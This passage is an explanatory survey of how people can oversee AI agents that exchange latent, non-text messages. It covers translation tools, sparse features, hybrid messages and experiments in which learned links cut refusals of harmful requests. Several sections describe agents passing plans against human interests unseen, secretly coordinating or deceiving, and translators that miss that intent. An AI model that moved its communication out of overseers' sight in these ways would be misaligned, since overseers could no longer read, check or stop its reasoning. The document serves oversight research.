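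To reconstruct such a sequence, investigators need nearly all the transcripts. OpenAI first supplied about 285, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion, but these contained only about 30 per cent of the relevant activity. The later set included every transcript that mentioned the board. To test whether this set was complete, Wijk and colleagues picked 100 messages at random and had an AI agent look for who had posted them. The agent traced 93 to the exact action that posted them and linked six more to a likely author or script.

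People also need to know the order of events, because a message can't have caused something that happened before anyone read it. The transcripts had no times for individual actions, so Wijk and colleagues estimated them from moments when an agent happened to see the time, for instance after asking its computer for the date. In a test on about 139,000 known times, the median error was about 12 seconds, but the largest was about nine hours. When a group changes direction within an hour, an error that large can make an effect appear to come before its cause.

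Even when the order is clear, an agent may have read a message and then done what it would have done anyway. Wijk and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol rate, from 1 to 5, how much each important message changed what its reader did. They squared the ratings, so one rating of 5 counted as much as 25 ratings of 1. By this measure, the most influential post was a bundle of code for placing modified programs in the shared repository.

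The ratings help readers decide what to read first, but they are an AI's interpretation of the text rather than a test of cause and effect. Agents may say that a message persuaded them when they had already decided, or act on one without mentioning it. A proper test would restart an agent many times from just before it read the message, sometimes with the message and sometimes without, and compare what it did. For a group of hundreds, the test would also have to restore the shared store and the other agents to their states at that moment. Saving those states regularly would make this possible, but a written transcript alone is not enough.

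## Can people read what agents exchange in latent form?

Suppose the testing agent from the earlier examples writes to the repairing agent, "The database cannot store passwords longer than 20 characters." An engineer can find that sentence in the log, quote it to the testing agent and ask what evidence supports it. If the system holds messages for approval, the engineer can also block this one before the repairing agent acts on it.

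If the testing agent passes its cache instead, the system can still save the numbers and hold them back. But the engineer can't quote a sentence from them or recognise a claim to object to. Until someone translates the record, it doesn't meet the first condition of legibility, which is that people can work out what it means.

### Can a plan pass between agents without being written?

*Persistent Latent Misalignment, a new dimension of misalignment?*, a forum post about LatentMAS, describes the written handover as a bottleneck because a thought must become text before it can reach the next agent. A latent handover removes this step, so an agent that formed even part of a plan against human interests could pass it on without anyone seeing it. The plan might grow, fade or become unstable as it moved between agents. The post's author knows of no studies that have tested this.

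One reply is that text was never a complete record, since agents can leave out their real reasons. Even when agents write a plan down, people may not read it in time, as the July attack on Hugging Face showed.

This reply only partly addresses the worry. Agents limited to text can hide their motives, but anything they tell each other must still appear in a message or a file. A latent link removes that safeguard, and Cheng and colleagues' test with made-up facts showed that such a link can deliver specific content.

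It seems possible to pass a plan this way, but there is no good evidence yet that agents do so by accident. A plan is more complicated than a made-up fact, and on ordinary benchmarks the receivers in LatentMAS made little use of what the messages contained. *Beyond the Transcript* (2026) studies agents that secretly coordinate their bids in a market, and proposes logging each latent message together with what the receiver publicly does next. Investigators could use the log to test a message's effect even if they couldn't read it.

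### Matching a message to a sentence

Attempts to translate agents' messages began before the current language models. *Translating Neuralese* (Andreas, Dragan and Klein, 2017) studied small networks that had learned to play cooperative games by sending each other lists of 64 numbers, a private code the paper called neuralese. In one game, two cars had to reach their destinations without colliding, although neither could see the other.

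Nobody speaks both neuralese and English, so there were no parallel texts to learn from. Andreas and colleagues instead treated a message and a sentence as equivalent if they would lead a listener to the same beliefs about the sender's situation. Their method works like this:

1. For a message $z$, calculate how likely each possible situation of the sender, $x_a$, is for a listener who receives $z$ and is in situation $x_b$. This gives a belief, $\beta(z, x_b) = p(x_a \mid z, x_b)$.
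2. Do the same for each sentence $z'$ that people use in the game. For the driving game, the researchers recorded almost 400 games between people, with more than 2,000 messages.
3. Measure how far apart the two beliefs are, averaged over the situations in which a sender might use both:

$$q(z, z') = \mathbb{E}\left[D_{KL}\big(\beta(z, x_b)\,\|\,\beta(z', x_b)\big)\right]$$

4. Choose the sentence with the lowest $q$. A score of 0 means that both lead to identical beliefs.

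They could have looked for the sentence that makes the listener act correctly, but that sentence can be false. Suppose one language has a word for each of three shapes, while another has only "few" and "many", for the number of sides. The listener has to pull one of two levers according to the shape's size. A hexagon has many sides, but "few" is the only word that guarantees the right lever, so this method would translate "hexagon" as "few".

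In theory, translating by belief reduces performance only slightly. For simplified games with rewards between 0 and 1, Andreas and colleagues proved that a rational listener loses at most $\sqrt{2D}$ in average reward if $q$ is no greater than $D$. For example, if $D$ is 0.02, the loss is at most 0.2.

The method worked well when agents described colours. A simulated human listener did slightly better with translated colour messages than with people's own descriptions. The driving game was much harder. Given a message and two possible situations, the listener had to pick the one the sender had been in:

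| Message | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| From an agent, read by another agent | 85% |
| From a person, read by the simulated person | 77% |
| From an agent, translated by belief, read by the simulated person | 57% |
| From an agent, with a random translation, read by the simulated person | 50% |

The simulated person agreed with real people's judgements 77 per cent of the time in this game, so the scores are only approximate. Still, the translation lost most of what the agents could tell each other about their situation. The method also needs a list of possible situations and a set of human sentences about them, which is feasible for two cars at a junction but much harder for agents that can work on almost any subject.

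### Turning hidden states into words

Another way to read hidden states is to use the part of a language model that already turns them into words. The simplest tool, the logit lens, multiplies a hidden state from an intermediate layer by the matrix that the model normally applies only at the end. This gives a score for every token, and the highest-scoring tokens serve as a rough description of the state. The method works fairly well in late layers and less well in early ones, where the model represents things differently.

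Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, correct for this difference with a tool called the Jacobian lens. It asks which words a hidden state tends to make the model say, now or later:

1. Take the hidden state $h_\ell$ at layer $\ell$ and calculate how a tiny change in it would alter the final-layer states at the same position and every later one.
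2. Average these effects over many positions in 1,000 texts. The result is one matrix, $J_\ell$, for each layer.
3. Multiply a new hidden state by this matrix, and then apply the model's usual last step:

$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_{\text{out}}\, \text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

4. Sort the tokens by score and read the top few.

If $J_\ell$ is the identity, this is the logit lens. Averaging over many texts is meant to separate what a state generally makes the model likely to output from what the model outputs in one particular context. The tuned lens instead learns to predict the model's final output from each layer. Gurnee and colleagues found it less useful for reading intermediate steps because it tends to show the final answer instead.

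In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was told to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a crooked painting. The copied sentence didn't mention fruit, but "orange" topped the lens's list in a range of layers. When the model was told to work out 3² − 2 while copying the same sentence, "nine" appeared in the middle layers and "seven" in later ones. The lens can therefore reveal some reasoning that the model doesn't write down.

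They also tested whether these words affect the model's answers. When they asked the model to think of a sport, the lens showed "Soccer" just before the model named it. When they replaced the soccer component of the hidden states with the rugby component, the model answered "Rugby". They then split the model's representations of many concepts into the part the lens could read and the rest. Swapping the readable part put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59 per cent of trials, while swapping the rest did so in 5 per cent.

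The readable part accounted for about 6 or 7 per cent of the variation in these representations. According to Anthropic's summary, when the researchers prevented the model from using this part, it still produced fluent text and recalled simple facts but lost its more complex abilities. The lens is therefore more useful for finding deliberate reasoning than that small share suggests, though it leaves most of what the model computes unread.

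Applying the lens to latent messages would take further work. These experiments read the states of one model at a time, and the averages came from ordinary text. A LatentMAS message consists of keys and values, so the system would also have to save the hidden states they were computed from. The lens might also be less reliable on latent steps than on text. Interlat's messages are hidden states from the last layer, where the lens mostly shows the next word. For some links, developers could train a model to write out the message as text, as Wu and colleagues did with Draft-KV.

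### Do sparse features form a vocabulary?

A message might be easier to read if it consisted of a few recurring parts. *Post-Hoc Sparse Coding of Latent Communication Between Vision-Language Model Agents* (Wu and Zhu, 2026) looks for such parts in Vision Wormhole, a system that lets different models exchange latent messages through the route they normally use for images. Every message has 1,026 positions with 512 numbers each, about 2 megabytes, however much information it carries.

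Wu and Zhu trained a sparse autoencoder on these messages. It describes each position as a weighted sum of at most a few features from a dictionary of 4,096. With four features per position, a message shrank to 16 kilobytes, or 1/128 of its original size. When receivers worked from the reconstructed messages, their average accuracy on seven tests fell from 49.85 to 49.77 per cent. Accuracy on one programming test fell more, from 39.63 to 35.98 per cent.

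In the main version of the dictionary, which allowed 16 features per position, only 50 of the 4,096 features were ever active, and the same ones turned up almost everywhere. School mathematics and programming shared 92 per cent of the features that either used, so people can tell little about a message's subject from which features are active. Any detailed content would have to lie in the features' strengths and positions.

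The small number may also be an accident of training, as Wu and Zhu acknowledge. Most of the meaningful content was in 18 positions, which would take up 18 kilobytes at lower precision without a dictionary. When Wu and Zhu removed features, they measured the damage to the reconstructed message, not the effect on the receiver's answers. Nobody has yet shown that a particular feature means the same thing to a receiver each time it occurs.

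### How can a translation be plausible and wrong?

Suppose a lens applied to the testing agent's message gives "password", "empty" and "network". An engineer might conclude that an empty password caused a network fault. The agent might instead have ruled out the network and blamed the password. The list doesn't show how the words are related, so the engineer has to guess and can easily be wrong.

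A word may also appear on the list without reflecting what the model intends or believes. Gurnee and colleagues found that a concept appeared in the lens more often when they told models to ignore it than when they didn't mention it, though less often than when they told models to think about it. An agent told "never deceive the user" might therefore have "deceive" among its top words simply because it was following that instruction.

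The absence of a word from the lens output is equally hard to interpret. In another experiment, a model read a passage whose next word had to be an adjective. It chose a suitable adjective, but the label "adjective" appeared in the lens output only when the question asked for the part of speech. The model had used the information without representing it in a form the lens could read.

Complete sentences might not solve the problem. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, cited in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), train language models to explain activations in words. Such an explanation could express "not the network", but it could also add a plausible detail that the activations don't support. *Reflections on Neuralese*, an online essay, says that some latent messages may have no wording that is both short and accurate.

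The essay also explains why a translator that works for cooperative agents may fail with deceptive ones. Suppose a user asks for secure code. One agent's message means that it will write the code faithfully, and another's means that it will deceive the user while writing it. A translator that matches messages to the situations behind them could translate both as "The user wants secure code." This is true in both cases but omits whether the agent intends to deceive the user. Developers could treat the agent's intention as part of the situation, but they would then need examples in which they already knew the intention.

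The best way to check a translation is to use it to predict what the receiving agent will do. If the testing agent's message is translated as blaming an empty password, replacing that part of the message with a network fault should change what the repairing agent fixes. Researchers could adapt Zhang and Emu's message-swapping test to check this. A wrong prediction would reveal that a plausible translation was mistaken, though a correct one wouldn't prove that the translation was complete.

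### Do agents refuse less when learned links replace text?

Huzaifa, Mavali and Eisenhofer (2026) found in *Safety of Latent Communication in Multi-Agent Systems* that testing each agent's safety separately, instead of reading the messages, can miss a serious change. They connected ordinary models through small networks, or links, that convert up to 80 of the sender's hidden states into inputs for the receiver. They trained the links on 1,904 harmless mathematics examples and left the models unchanged.

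The experiments covered three arrangements: two agents, three agents in a line, and two experts that report to a summariser. Each arrangement ran once with text messages and once with learned links. Four collections of harmful requests measured how much the system complied, on a scale from 0 (least) to 100 (most). MATH500 measured ordinary mathematical ability.

| Arrangement | Harmful compliance, text | Harmful compliance, links | MATH500, text | MATH500, links |
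|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two agents | 4.4 | 31.1 | 51.5% | 65.3% |
| Three in a line | 3.2 | 31.7 | 58.3% | 59.5% |
| Two experts and a summariser | 12.5 | 20.8 | 80.6% | 76.8% |

The links also cut the number of tokens by 30 to 53 per cent. A developer who looked only at cost and mathematics scores might well see the first two systems as improvements.

The harmful answers seem to come partly from a change in how the receiver begins its response. Its probability of opening with a refusal was 0.82 when it worked alone and 0.84 when it received text, but only 0.29 with a trained link. The model could still refuse: when the researchers forced the two-agent system to start its answer with "Sorry", harmful compliance fell from 31.1 to 1.6. Huzaifa and colleagues suggest that training on mathematics rewarded the link for getting answers but not for preserving refusals.

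The link teams differed from the text teams both in using latent messages and in having extra training. Earlier research that Huzaifa and colleagues cite found that further training can weaken a single model's safety behaviour even when the training data are harmless. Learned links may therefore reduce refusals because of the extra training rather than because the messages are latent. The result may not apply to LatentMAS, which has no trained links. The models were also small, with 1 to 8 billion parameters.

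Attackers who could influence the training raised harmful compliance much further. Huzaifa and colleagues reversed this increase by retraining the links to penalise harmful answers and reward correct answers to harmless questions. Across nine attacked systems, average harmful compliance fell from 70.3 to 4.8, lower than with the original links. Average accuracy on MATH500 returned to its original level, but accuracy on hard science questions stayed almost three points lower. Developers can therefore make learned links safer without being able to read them, if they test the whole system and know which harms to look for.

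### Does a hybrid message contain the reasons?

Another option is to keep part of each message in text. In *HyLaT* (Mou, Wang and colleagues, 2026), each agent sends six latent vectors followed by a short written statement. The vectors are for explanations and reasoning, and the text is for answers and commitments.

Training has two stages. In the first, a model practises answering each question both after writing out an explanation and after producing six vectors instead. The training pushes the model's hidden states just before the answer to match in both cases, so that the vectors take over the explanation's role. In the second stage, agents learn from conversations in which they receive each other's vectors and text.

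Mou and colleagues tested groups of three agents based on Llama-3.2-1B, a very small model. The agents discussed questions from eight datasets over two rounds:

| Group | Average accuracy | Tokens per question | Time per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, text | 49.5% | 1,248 | 13.2 s |
| Trained, text | 58.4% | 505 | 5.5 s |
| Trained, HyLaT | 57.8% | 72 | 1.5 s |
| Trained, latent until the last round | 56.2% | 57 | 0.7 s |

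Most of the accuracy gain over the untrained group came from training, since the trained text group scored slightly higher than HyLaT. But HyLaT used about a seventh of the trained text group's tokens and just over a quarter of its time. The written part added 1.6 points compared with a group that used only latent messages until the end, but it doubled the running time. It also lets a HyLaT agent work with agents that understand only text.

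However, this division leaves the agent's reasons out of the text, and an overseer needs those more than its decisions. If the repairing agent used HyLaT, it might write, "I'm cutting passwords to 20 characters," and leave the reason, "because of the database limit", in the vectors. The engineer could see what the agent had committed to and stop it, which is an advantage over a purely latent message. But the engineer would need to know the reason to discover that it rested on a false entry in the shared store.

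The engineer could ask the agent to write out its explanation, which Mou and colleagues' trained models can still do. When Mou and colleagues made HyLaT agents write everything, accuracy was about the same (56.9 per cent), but they used 639 tokens per question. The agent would also be writing a new explanation, not translating the vectors it had already sent. Training makes the two versions agree just before the answer, but they may still contain different reasons.

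It is also unclear how much reasoning the vectors carry. Accuracy remained stable when Mou and colleagues added moderate random noise to them. They attribute this to the written part, which preserves the most important information, but the receivers might also have made little use of the vectors. The vectors clustered by the dataset each question came from, which suggests that they contained some information about the topic but does not show that they contained reasoning. Mou and colleagues acknowledge that the latent part remains opaque.

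Brito and Baquero point out that the cache behind a short text may contain much more than the text does, so the text can give false reassurance. Liu proposes pairing a visible text with a latent payload. This would serve oversight better if the text gave the main reasons and the payload held only bulky detail, such as a test log. That would probably save less, because explanations account for much of what agents write.

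### How many messages can a person follow?

Even a good translation is of little use if people can't keep up with it. *Interpretable Learned Emergent Communication for Human-Agent Teams* (Karten, Tucker and colleagues, 2022) studied this with people who joined teams of game-playing agents. The agents had developed their own signals by playing with one another, and were not language models.

In the first experiment, a parent searched a grid for a lost child, and the child could send one signal about its location. A person played one role and an agent the other. For half of the 76 participants, similar signals stood for nearby places. For the other half, each signal was an arbitrary label. Teams in the first group needed 12.7 steps on average, compared with 13.6 in the second.

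This advantage came mainly from people who played the child and chose which signal to send. People who played the parent and interpreted the agent's signal did not do significantly better with either set. The experiment is therefore better evidence that people can learn to send signals in the agents' code than that they can learn to read it. Both sets had a fixed number of separate signals, so the experiment doesn't show whether people do better with separate signals than with continuous ones.

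The second experiment varied how often agents sent messages. Each of 126 people drove a car through a junction among several agents they couldn't see. An interface converted the agents' messages into warning triangles where other cars were likely to be.

| Agents' message budget | Successful crossings | Average reaction time |
|---|---|---|
| Every step | 74.6% | 1.12 s |
| Half of the steps | 80.1% | 0.98 s |
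| 30% of the steps | 79.1% | 1.16 s |

People did better with fewer messages, but reacted fastest with a medium number. Karten and colleagues suggest that frequent messages overloaded participants, while rare ones made them remember more. The participants saw triangles on a map and never had to interpret the signals themselves, so these results concern the amount of information people receive once the signals have been translated.

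That problem of quantity would be much larger for language models. Applying a lens to every layer of the 36-layer model in the earlier LatentMAS example would produce 1,440 lists of words for a single handover of 40 latent steps. An overseer would need a tool to pick out the few that matter. Karten and colleagues' agents learned when to send a message by practising one game with a clear measure of success, whereas an overseer's tool would have to recognise important messages in a task it had not been prepared for.
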